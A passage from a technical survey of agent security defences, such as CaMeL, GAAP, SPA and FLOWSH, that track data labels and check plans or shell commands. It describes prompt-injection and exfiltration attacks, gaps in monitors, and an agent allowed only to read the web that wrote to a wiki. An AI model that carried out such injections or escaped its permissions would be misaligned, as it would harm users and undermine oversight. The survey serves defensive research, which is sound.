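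One of their examples shows how hard it is to decide what to block. An agent tries to write a man's psychiatric diagnoses on a page that his ex-wife can read, and FlowSeal blocks it. The agent then writes that it is supporting the client through standard wellness protocols, and FlowSeal allows it. The new text omits the diagnoses, but the ex-wife can still infer that he is receiving some kind of care. Ana would have the same problem with a sentence like "most of the increase comes from one senior hire".

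FlowSeal also can't protect a record that nobody registered, and in one test it released a health detail for this reason. Label tracking handles this better if the label covers the whole source. For example, a new bonus in `salaries.txt` gets the file's label without anyone listing it.

FlowSeal can also be too strict. In another test, where the data's owner was willing to approve a legitimate request, the agent shared the requested items only 32.7% of the time with FlowSeal, compared with 61% to 86% with four prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues found that FlowSeal asked the owner for consent less often, so some people who were entitled to the data never received it.

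## Can an agent's plan be checked before it runs?

Software that checks each tool call as it is made can refuse an email to Dana, but by then the assistant may already have changed a file or written to someone else. An ordinary agent has no plan to check beforehand, because the model chooses each call only after seeing the result of the last one. Several systems therefore have the model write its plan as a program first. Standard program analysis, like the kind Symmaries applies to Java, can then work out which data could reach which call before any tool runs.

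### Plans as programs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program, but never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model reads that output when the program needs a summary or a particular value, but it can't change the program. An instruction hidden in the supplier's figures therefore can't add a step to Ana's task.

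The program can still pass bad data to a legitimate step. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. An agent that reads the invoice and pays it, as the user asked, pays the attacker. CaMeL defends against this with a custom interpreter that gives every value a capability, a record of where the value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' capabilities against that tool's policy. A payment tool's policy might require the recipient to come from a trusted source. Girrens and Wang point out that such policies can express rules that a simple ordering of labels can't, but that the guarantee then depends on somebody writing every policy correctly.

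CaMeL fixes the plan early, but its interpreter checks capabilities only when the program reaches a call, so it can refuse a call after earlier ones have already taken effect. The interpreter also follows only the branch that runs, which is how the program with the variable `rich` leaked a bank balance. An analysis of the program's text can cover both branches.

### Ana's task as code

GAAP, the system that asks users which private data may go to which outside party, has a model write Python code, then analyses that code before running it. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP to rely on fewer trusted components than CaMeL. They assume that an attacker may control the request, everything the model reads and the model itself, so the whole program could be malicious.

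Here is a simplified program for the accidental leak. The comments show which of Ana's files can reach each value or call.

```python
budget   = read_file("budget.txt")         # budget.txt
salaries = read_file("salaries.txt")       # salaries.txt
summary  = summarise(budget + salaries)    # budget.txt, salaries.txt
send_email("dana@example.com", summary)    # budget.txt, salaries.txt -> Dana
```

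In GAAP's analysis, data comes from tool results and a store of private values, and it leaves through the arguments of tool calls. The analysis uses Pyre, a type checker for Python, and takes up to 20 seconds per task. For this program, it would find that both files may reach Dana and the model behind `summarise`. GAAP then runs the program and, at each call, compares these flows with the permissions Ana has given. If she hasn't decided whether Dana may have `salaries.txt`, GAAP pauses and asks her. If she refuses, it blocks the email. Without the program's second line, the question would be only about `budget.txt`.

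GAAP computes the flows before the first call but checks permissions one call at a time, so Ana isn't asked about branches that never run. Like CaMeL, however, it can leave a task half done, as would happen here if the program emailed Ben first and Ana then refused permission.

### Private values, permissions and past disclosures

GAAP keeps three databases on the user's side. The first holds private values such as a date of birth or a password, each under a name. The model receives the names but not the values. Users are supposed to leave private values out of their requests too, for example by writing "Given my age, am I eligible to vote in the United States?" without stating their age, because GAAP doesn't protect anything typed into the request. When a program needs a value that isn't in the database, GAAP prompts the user to supply it. The user can decline, for instance if the proposed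 name would itself reveal something private.

Each row of the permission database records "allow" or "deny" for one data item and one outside party. The database starts empty because people differ in what they consider private and whom they deal with. Over time, Ana's rows for `salaries.txt` would add up to the reader set {Ana, Ben}. Ana can also allow a disclosure just once, and GAAP then records the disclosure but doesn't store the permission.

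That record goes into the third database, the disclosure log, along with the time and the arguments of the call. GAAP needs the log because a program's text doesn't show what earlier programs did. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests, the user had previously let GAAP copy `secret_info.txt` into a remote database. A later task was to read the database and email the results to someone. The new program didn't mention the file, so analysing that program alone would have missed the flow. GAAP found the earlier disclosure in the log and asked whether the recipient could have `secret_info.txt`.

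The log covers only data that went through GAAP. If the file had been uploaded by hand, GAAP could only have shown the user a vaguer question about sharing that database's output. The log can also grow without limit, and Stanley and colleagues leave compressing it to future work.

### GAAP's results

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5 on 20 tasks, most adapted from other sources, using 10 servers with 48 tools. They also tried three injected instructions. The first told the agent to add the user's Social Security number to every tool call, the second to put the user's phone number in every email, and the third to use the Social Security number wherever a task needed the phone number. None of these attacks succeeded against GAAP. Against an unprotected agent, the first succeeded in 75% of tasks and the other two in every task where they could apply.

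Tracking where data came from helps when an attack puts a Social Security number in an email in place of a phone number. Stanley and colleagues compared GAAP, which checks a value's origin and not its appearance, with a language model that judges each call and with Conseca, which has an isolated model write rules for the calls. The other two systems allowed the swap every time. A Social Security number can pass for a phone number in an email. However, the attack applied to only two tasks, or 10% of the total.

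The table shows how many tasks each system completed when not under attack. The researchers ran their own tasks five times and those from the AgentDojo benchmark three times.

| System | GAAP's 20 tasks | AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unprotected agent | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| GAAP | 76.0% | 64.6% |
| Judging model | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| Conseca | 72.0% | 45.3% |
| CaMeL, one attempt | not tested | 64.6% |
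| CaMeL, up to ten attempts | not tested | 71.0% |

The loss is small on GAAP's own tasks and about 15 percentage points on AgentDojo. CaMeL does better when the model can rewrite the program after an error and try again, but each new attempt may repeat calls that already had effects, such as sending an email.

GAAP interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks, about twice per task. Clearing the permissions after each task raised the number to 58, so remembering answers reduces interruptions even when the tasks are quite different. GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent on average, but cost slightly less to run.

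Twenty tasks and three attacks make a small test, and all three attacks copy a private value into a call. A malicious program has other options:

```python
if ben_salary > 80000:
    send_email("dana@example.com", "approved")
```

Stanley and colleagues don't discuss implicit flows like this one. If GAAP's analysis follows only the data, it would allow the email without asking Ana. This would be a serious gap, because GAAP assumes an attacker may write the program and promises that such an attacker learns no unauthorised private data. A `pc` label like the one in Symmaries would close the gap, but Ana would then have to answer more questions.

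### When the next step depends on unread data

A program can contain an `if`, so it can choose between emailing Dana and emailing Ben after reading the budget. But no model can write the program for "do what the supplier asks in this file" until something reads the file. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) identifies this as one way agents depart from ordinary program analysis, because the program may not be fixed before it runs if an agent can revise its plans, memory and generated code along the way.

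GAAP handles these tasks by planning repeatedly. A program can end by returning the data it has read to the model, which then writes another program. Because the model's provider counts as an outside party, GAAP first asks the user's permission to share the data. It then attaches that data's labels to every call in the next program. One of the 20 tasks works this way. The user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a text file, which turn out to be for getting a restaurant's menu and ordering a coffee.

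Repeated planning restores much of the agent loop's flexibility, but it also brings back the accumulation of labels and the risk of injection, since the model writes each later program after reading text that may contain an injected instruction. GAAP's design allows this because it protects only confidentiality. An injected instruction could make the agent order twenty coffees, provided the order disclosed nothing that the user hadn't authorised.

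Girrens and Wang make the opposite choice in SPA, where the planner writes one complete plan per request and never receives a tool result. The plan language is deliberately small, with six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, send data to a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, and loop. It has no arithmetic or text formatting, so a checker can determine which values each step depends on. A plan can still respond to data the planner hasn't read, because the quarantined model can extract a value for a later step to branch on. However, the planner can't add new steps in response to that data.

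The check happens entirely before the run. For a call to tool f with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, SPA computes

ℓ = pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

and accepts the call only if ℓ ⊑ in(f), where in(f) is the most restrictive label the tool may receive. The result gets the label ℓ ⊔ out(f), where out(f) accounts for data that the tool itself brings in. These two labels are a very short summary, with in(f) as the guard and out(f) as the effect. Because ℓ includes `pc`, SPA would catch the "approved" email.

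The summaries lack the detail Ana needs, however, because SPA gives each tool one fixed pair of labels. A single `read_file` tool would need an output label strict enough for `salaries.txt`, so the checker would reject even a plan that sends Dana only the budget. `send_email` has the same problem, because Ben and Dana would share one input label. Ana would need a separate tool for each file and recipient, or a checker that also used the file names and addresses written in the plan.

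If the checker rejects a plan, SPA ends the request without asking for another plan. Some tasks therefore fail when a small revision might have saved them, but this also avoids automatic retries, which Garby and colleagues used to extract a secret from CaMeL one bit at a time.

SPA also has to work across requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, on Monday a user asks the agent for an invoice, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If Tuesday's planner read the stored invoice, an injection in it could affect the new plan. SPA therefore shows the planner only a description of each stored result, such as its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. When the new plan runs, it can use the stored content, which keeps its original label.

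Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Without label checks, only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded, so planning before reading prevented nearly all of them. The checks stopped those four, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about half of the plans, mostly because they passed untrusted tool results to tools that required trusted input. As with FIDES, a stronger model can't avoid such a rejection when the task requires acting on outside data.

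Girrens and Wang also split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into series of two to five requests. With checks on, later plans retrieved the needed result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one. Without label checks, hiding the contents from the planner lowered task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. They acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of injections that take effect in a later request.

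### Languages with the check built in

CaMeL and SPA rely on purpose-built interpreters and checkers. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) instead uses Haskell, one of the programming languages whose compilers can already reject unsafe programs. A Haskell program's type shows what kinds of effect it may have. For example, a program of type `Int` can compute a whole number but can't delete a file or contact a server. The paper's system, ELBA, gives the model a list of functions and a required type, and runs the resulting program only if the compiler confirms that it has that type. If the check fails, none of the program's tools run, and the model receives the error and tries again. There were 0.13 retries per run on average.

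A type can also enforce a rule about where data comes from. In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from a computer science database. The database lookup returns entries of a type that no other function can create, and the function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only that type. Across 100 tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, none of the 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

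The same technique would work for Ana. A developer could define a type `ForDana` that only `read_budget` produces and `email_dana` requires, along with a version of `summarise` that turns one `ForDana` text into another. A program that emailed Dana the salaries wouldn't compile. But somebody would have to write these types in advance for each group of readers, and trust that the new `summarise` passes on only what it received.

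For labels in general, Zhou and colleagues reuse LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs. Each computation has a current label, which works like the label of the agent's context in FIDES. The compiler can guarantee in advance that every tool call will go through LIO's check, but not that the call will pass it, so Ana's email could still fail partway through.

ELBA handles unread data through recursion. A program can call the model again with data it has just read, and the model writes a smaller program to continue. The new program must have the type that the first program requires at that point, so it can't gain permissions that the first one lacked. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call a model this way. LIO can also run such a call in isolation and return a sealed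 result, which the main program can pass on without reading. The inner model resembles a quarantined model, except that it may use tools, subject to its own current label.

ELBA completed 8 to 10 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its policies on, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against either system, even without policies, because the models resisted them. The researchers then simulated a worse case by replacing the inner model's task with the attacker's instructions. In 735 attempts per model, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because of its extra model calls.

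*ETAS*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), is a new language in which developers write an agent's workflow. Its compiler works out which operations the workflow may request and in what order. Let A be the set of request sequences that the program could produce, and P the set that a rule permits. The program satisfies the rule if

every initial part of every sequence in A belongs to P

Suppose a coding agent may change a repository only after requesting approval. The compiler accepts a program that requests approval first, whether or not it then makes the change. It rejects a program if every possible sequence of actions breaks the rule. If only some sequences do, the compiler leaves a monitor in place to block forbidden actions during the run.

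ETAS records requested operations even when other code intercepts them. In a dry run, for instance, a developer may replace the operation that changes the repository with one that does nothing. Languages that track effects usually drop an intercepted operation from the program's type, so a reviewer agent that must never request a change could request one without the compiler detecting it. In ETAS, the request stays in the record, so the compiler rejects the program.

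These rules cover operations but not the data in them. Reading a file and then sending an email counts as the same sequence whether the file is `budget.txt` or `salaries.txt`. The approval rule only requires the agent to ask for approval, so other code has to check that the person agreed. Tan and colleagues' safety tests came out as intended, but they covered only six short programs, four with deliberate errors, and ten scenarios with a coding agent. They don't show how often real workflows would need the monitor.

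### Fixed workflow graphs

Many developers limit what a model can plan by drawing up a graph. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which steps may follow. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts such graphs from four popular frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and checks them before deployment.

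Six of Agentproof's checks concern the shape of the graph. One detects dead ends, such as an email assistant that drafts replies to normal-priority messages but has no edge from the draft to the sending step. Another can check whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval. Agentproof also accepts rules about order, which it turns into small state machines and checks against all paths at once. When a check fails, Agentproof produces a path that shows the problem. In one workflow, ten random simulated runs didn't reveal that a review was missing after an email draft, but Agentproof found the problem.

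Xavier and colleagues wrote all 18 test workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the results show what the tool can detect but not how common the problems are. Five workflows had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. For LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by checking whether their names contain "human", so it can miss a real approval called `manager_review` and might count an automatic step called `human_check` as human approval.

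The rules themselves can also be wrong, and even a correct checker can't catch that. One of the sample policies, meant to require approval for deployments, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. In Agentproof's notation, this means that approval must come after deployment, so a team could deploy first and get approval later without breaking the rule.

Even with the right rules, the graph has no labels for data, so Ana's workflow would be `read_file`, `summarise`, `send_email` for both files and both recipients. Another sample policy requires an anonymising step within three steps of fetching personal data, but the graph can't show whether that step receives the same data, or whether the original also goes somewhere else. In a similar example from Barke and Murali, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies, all without breaking a rule that covers only reading and replying. To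 rule out such leaks, Agentproof would need labels on the data that passes along each edge and a summary for every node, including those where a model writes the text.

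## What can be checked when a tool runs arbitrary commands?

Checking a plan or a single call requires a summary of each tool, but the shell, one of the tools agents use most, has no useful summary. A shell is a program that runs text commands, and a command can start any other program on the computer. Coding agents use shells to build and test software, and office assistants use them to search files and convert documents. The agent's software represents all of these uses as one tool with one argument, the command.

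### Why a shell has no useful summary

A command's effects depend partly on the scripts it loads. `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `cargo build`, which compiles a software project. If one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, even though nothing in the command suggests this.

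Whether a command leaks data can also depend on the state of the machine. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The second upload leaks the inventory.

Testing can produce summaries of what many individual commands do. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) ran commands with many combinations of options and files, and derived correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands from the results. But it generated 8,749,056 configurations for `rm`, which deletes files, even with at most four options at a time. It also didn't vary environment variables, which are settings that can change a command's behaviour. No number of test runs could produce a useful summary of `python3`, because it can run any script.

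A sound summary of the whole shell would have to list every file the agent can open or change and every server it can reach. Like the pessimistic summaries for unanalysed code, it would be safe but very restrictive. Under this summary, any command might send `salaries.txt` to any of those servers, so Ana would have to approve every command.

Many products instead search the command's text for dangerous patterns. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that these filters contributed to 52 of them. A filter that blocks `rm` doesn't block Python's `os.remove`, which also deletes files. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that checks on tool calls also miss actions inside scripts, such as a `git commit` in a script the agent wrote earlier.

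### Approval fatigue

The usual fallback is to ask the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and became less attentive to each prompt as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a figure of 97% in August.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than Ana would be. Still, the low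 refusal rate early in a session suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, which is a reason for caution about systems such as GAAP that remember a user's answers.

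A model can review commands instead. Anthropic has made model review the default on most of its subscription plans, and its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

### How FLOWSH checks a command

FLOWSH, the shell that Kim and colleagues built, observes what a command does instead of predicting it:

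1. FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox that limits it to monitored files and a network proxy, which relays its requests. The command starts with the label of the agent's context, joined with the labels of any hidden variables in its arguments.
2. A monitor in the operating system records every file that the command, or any program it starts, opens for reading. FLOWSH joins each file's label to the command's label.
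3. Changes to files go into a temporary layer. The command can see them, but other programs can't.
4. Before the proxy forwards a network request, FLOWSH checks whether data with the command's current label may go to that server. It also joins the server's label to the command's label before any response arrives.
5. When the command ends, FLOWSH checks its final label against the policy for each changed file. It applies the changes if they all pass, and otherwise asks the user.
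6. The command's output and the changed files get the final label.

Let F be the files that the command opened and E the servers it contacted. The final label is then

ℓ = ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ⨆{label(f) : f ∈ F} ⊔ ⨆{label(e) : e ∈ E}

This resembles the rule in FIDES, except that FLOWSH uses the inputs it observed instead of a declared read set. If the monitor loses a record, FLOWSH assumes the command may have read any file and gives the command the most restrictive label.

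FLOWSH can wait until the end to check file changes because discarding them leaves the original files untouched. It can't wait with a network request because Ana's computer can't take data back once the server has received it. This applies even to requests that only fetch a page. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web managed to write to a public wiki.

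The user accepts or rejects all of a command's file changes together, because applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. When a request is blocked, the command receives an error and continues. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination for a new command. If the agent repeats the old command, any requests that succeeded the first time may be sent twice.

YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, also stages changes, and it shows the agent what each command did. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. YoloFS asks the user before a command reads a sensitive file, because reading a secret cannot be undone. FLOWSH instead allows the read and restricts where the data can go afterwards.

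This only works if the labels outlast the command. FLOWSH stores each label in the file system's record of the file, so the label survives a restart. All of the file's names share that record, which prevents the aliasing leak through `shared/notes.txt` described earlier. FLOWSH also keeps a separate label for the file names in each folder, because a name can reveal something to a program that never opens the file.

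### A command that reads `salaries.txt`

Suppose Ana's assistant starts a new conversation and runs this command:

```
grep Ben salaries.txt > ben.txt && curl https://rates.example/eur
```

The first part copies every line that mentions Ben into a new file. The second fetches an exchange rate from a website, but `&&` means that it runs only if the first part succeeds. Under the strict rule about readers, FLOWSH would handle the command like this:

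| Event | Permitted readers of the command's data | What FLOWSH does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The command starts | everyone | confines it |
| `grep` opens `salaries.txt` | Ana, Ben | allows the read and records it |
| `grep` writes to `ben.txt` | Ana, Ben | holds the new file back |
| `curl` contacts the website | Ana, Ben | blocks the request |
| The command ends | Ana, Ben | saves `ben.txt` with the label {Ana, Ben} |

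The blocked request contains nothing from the file, but it would still let the website's operator infer that the file mentions Ben, since `grep` succeeds only if it finds a match. FLOWSH catches this implicit flow because the label covers everything the command does after opening the file.

With a semicolon in place of `&&`, `curl` would run whether or not `grep` found a match. FLOWSH would still block the request, because it can't distinguish the two cases. If the command ran `curl` first, the request would go through, because the command wouldn't have opened `salaries.txt` yet.

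Kim and colleagues used the permissive rule from FIDES in their tests, which would allow the original command's request unless the assistant had also read untrusted data.

### Results with and without an approver

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and on 17 office and software tasks of their own. They also built 19 attack cases. In 11, the attacker tries to overwrite a protected file, and in the other 8, to send out private data. They ran everything three times. They gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the model had received the injected text, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection.

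The evaluation compares FLOWSH with four other defences, three of which are sandboxes. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one protects important configuration files and limits network access to common development sites. The strict one blocks all file changes and limits network access to package repositories. The fourth defence, "labels without monitoring", tracks the agent's context but treats all shell output as private and untrusted, which is close to using the all-inclusive summary.

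In the first setting, each defence requests approval for anything it can't guarantee is safe. For the lax and standard sandboxes, this includes every shell command. An ideal approver rejects calls that the attack influenced and approves everything else.

| Defence | Own tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench completed | Approvals per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
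| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels without monitoring | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals on the researchers' own tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. The approval ratios are large partly because the lax sandbox requires approval for every command, even one that only reads a file. Real products can require fewer approvals than that. Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, or roughly sixfold, though that sandbox doesn't track where data goes.

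The comparison with labels alone is more informative because it isolates the benefit of observing commands. Both designs completed 67.8% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, but monitoring reduced approvals from 9.4 to 0.4 per completed task.

In the second setting, nobody is available to approve anything. The sandboxes run whatever their rules allow, and the two label-based designs block whatever would otherwise need a person's approval.

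| Defence | Own tasks completed | Terminal-Bench completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels without monitoring | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| FLOWSH | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

The attack totals differ because they exclude runs in which the injected text never reached the model. Three defences stopped every attack, and FLOWSH completed the most tasks of the three. It reduced task completion most on tasks that combine private and untrusted data, where it completed 6 of 27 runs without an approver and 21 of 27 with one.

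Tasks with private but trusted data needed no approvals at all, largely thanks to the permissive rule.

The ideal approver also never makes a mistake, but people do, which is the reason for reducing approvals. FLOWSH does make the approver's job easier. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first request concerned the attack itself. The request also identifies the protected file or the destination, which is more useful than the text of a command. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, which suggests that concrete information may help. But Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH's requests.

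### What observation from outside misses

FLOWSH tracks which files a command opened, but not which of them affected the output. It counts opening a file as reading all of it, even if the program used one line or none. It also ignores the order of reads and writes when it labels files. If a command writes a note about office rent and then opens `salaries.txt`, the note gets the label {Ana, Ben}.

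Tether, which also runs commands in a staged copy, has the same difficulty. Sistla and colleagues note that a program's requests to the operating system aren't enough, in general, to reconstruct its exact data flow, so Tether treats a read followed by a write as a flow. On two coding benchmarks, it blocked every attack within its scope, along with 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The researchers also proved that their policy prevents certain leaks over any sequence of actions. But the proof applies only to Tether's simplified description of what a command did, and they could test, but not prove, that this description is accurate.

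Tracking data inside each program would be more precise, but would require separate analysis for each programming language and could slow programs down. Commands in FLOWSH already took 0.4 to 1 second in the speed tests, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer.

Data can also move through channels that nobody monitors. FLOWSH closes several of these, including background processes that outlive a command and non-TCP network traffic, by not supporting them. This is safe but prevents some legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench, 21 of FLOWSH's 86 failures with an approver came from tasks that needed a background process, such as a server. Tether's results exclude runs that relied on background services or databases that Tether couldn't trace. ActPlane, which tracks labels in the operating system, doesn't cover side channels.

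Monitoring on Ana's computer also can't show what happens to data after it reaches a server. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, in which a malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's server, which the product needs to work. FLOWSH could also allow such an upload, because it gives each server one label regardless of whose account receives the data. Kim and colleagues suggest that future versions could also consider which credentials a request uses.

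## What can be specified when the callee is a learned model?

FLOWSH can observe which files a program opens, but Ana's `summarise` tool opens none. It is a language model that receives one long text and returns another. Whether the result may go to Dana depends on which parts of the input affected it, and neither the model's code nor its behaviour on the computer shows which parts did.

### Why there is no useful code to analyse

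Symmaries could find that the payroll method `record` returns `pay` and not `note`, because a particular line of the method returns `pay`. A language model also runs a program, which combines its input with billions of learned numbers called weights, but this program performs the same operations on every input. It has no branch or assignment that an analyst could inspect to learn that a sentence about office rent came from the budget alone.

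Most language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and use an operation called attention to move information between them. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average over the current token and the ones before it. When a head processes token t, it gives token i the weight

aₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ)

where the score sₜᵢ measures how well the two tokens match. Exponentials are always positive, so every earlier token within the head's range gets some weight. An analysis that looks only for a path from input to output will therefore find one almost everywhere. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, conclude that analyses requiring zero flow are either too conservative or too expensive to compute for language models.

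A tiny attention weight alone also doesn't prove that an input can be safely ignored. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs an attention head that gives one input a weight of about two billionths, even though changing that input would change the output. It found no case this extreme among 11,746 real flows in one model.

### The default summary of a model call

The safe default is the rule from FIDES, which gives the output the join of the labels of everything the model received:

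label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ)

Here m₁, …, mₙ are all the messages, including tool results and tool descriptions. LLMbda similarly labels each conversation with the join of the labels of all the messages sent in it. Separating the sources a model has mixed together is still a research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). But even this crude summary is better than none. CodeQL lost track of malicious text at a model call because it had no summary for the call.

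For a single call, the default is fairly accurate. Xu and colleagues collected model calls from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories and filled in plausible values for the inputs. Three language models then judged whether each output visibly used each input, either by repeating or transforming its content or by basing a decision on it. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs went unused. The default is a bigger problem for an agent, because its context contains everything it has read so far, and most of that may be irrelevant to the next call.

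### Inputs and recipients that are easy to miss

The default covers only what the software sends to the model, but a model's output can also depend on its training data. Suppose Ana's company trained `summarise` further on old salary reviews. The model might then mention Ben's pay in a summary of `budget.txt`, even if it never received `salaries.txt`. The read set should therefore include any private training data, and the output should get that data's label. Costa and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the model is trusted and public. This assumption is reasonable for many general-purpose models but not for one trained on a company's private files.

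Retained memory belongs in the read set too. If a service stores earlier conversations, salaries mentioned on Monday can affect a summary it writes on Tuesday. In the attack on ChatGPT's memory described earlier, the stored instructions made the application load an invisible image whose web address contained the user's text. Labels would have helped by keeping the instructions marked as untrusted when they entered memory, and the user's text marked as private when the application tried to load the image.

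An agent must not be able to change those labels itself. For memory kept in files, Kim and colleagues have FLOWSH discard any label that a shell command writes and store its own. Ana has no such control over a hosted service that keeps memory on its own servers. She can turn the memory off if the service allows it, or assume that every answer may contain anything she has ever sent.

Calling a hosted model also discloses the input to its provider. FIDES doesn't check this by default, because Costa and colleagues treat model queries as inconsequential and assume that adversaries can't observe them. They note that the software can also check policies before model queries. Ana would need that check, because only she and Ben are permitted to read `salaries.txt`. She would then have to add the provider to the permitted readers or use a model on her own computer. Any second model that judges whether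 a message is safe needs the same check, since it may receive the same private text.

Here is a default summary for `summarise` that includes these cases:

| Part of the summary | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Guard | the provider, if there is one, is a permitted reader of everything in the call |
| Read set | private training data and any retained memory |
| Write set | any retained memory and the provider's records |
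| Effect on labels | the output and the new records get the join of the labels of all inputs and the read set |

This isn't enough if the callee is a sub-agent, meaning a model with its own tools. Suppose Ana replaces `summarise` with an agent that can search the web. The agent might put part of the salary list in a search query, so the search company needs to be a permitted reader too. The search results are untrusted, so the summary must be treated as untrusted too.

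If nobody checks the sub-agent's calls individually, the summary must assume that it may call any of its tools with anything it has read. Let ℓ_in be the label of what it receives. The worst-case label of its context is

ℓ* = ℓ_in ⊔ ⨆{τ(x) : x is in the read set of one of its tools}

The guards of all the sub-agent's tools must hold for ℓ*. If one of those tools can email any address, the sub-agent may receive only public data and have access only to public files. A less restrictive solution is to pass the labels along and check each of the sub-agent's calls as it happens. A sub-agent that starts with a copy of the main conversation must also start with that conversation's label.

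### How labels grow until nothing may be sent

Suppose Ana adds a third file, `review.txt`, with notes on Ben's performance that only she may read. Her assistant also saves notes to a memory file at the end of each conversation and loads them at the start of the next one. The default rule gives this result:

| Event | Permitted readers of the assistant's next message |
| --- | --- |
| Monday's conversation starts with an empty memory | everyone |
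| The assistant reads `budget.txt` | Ana, Ben, Dana |
| It reads `salaries.txt` | Ana, Ben |
| It reads `review.txt` | Ana |
| It saves a note to memory | Ana |
| Tuesday's conversation loads the note | Ana |

From Tuesday on, the assistant can email only Ana, so it can't even ask Dana about lunch. Integrity labels have the same problem. Once the assistant saves a note while the supplier's text is in its context, every later conversation that loads the note starts out untrusted.

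Label growth can matter a lot even within a single task. In tests by Costa and colleagues with GPT-4o and no attack, enforcing integrity labels reduced the basic planner's completion rate from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks. It didn't reduce the rate on travel tasks, because the policy allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted data. The loss therefore depends on the policy as well as on how quickly labels grow.

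### Giving the model less data

The most reliable remedy is to keep unnecessary data out of the call, for example by sending only the budget to a quarantined model. The unchanged default summary then gives a better label.

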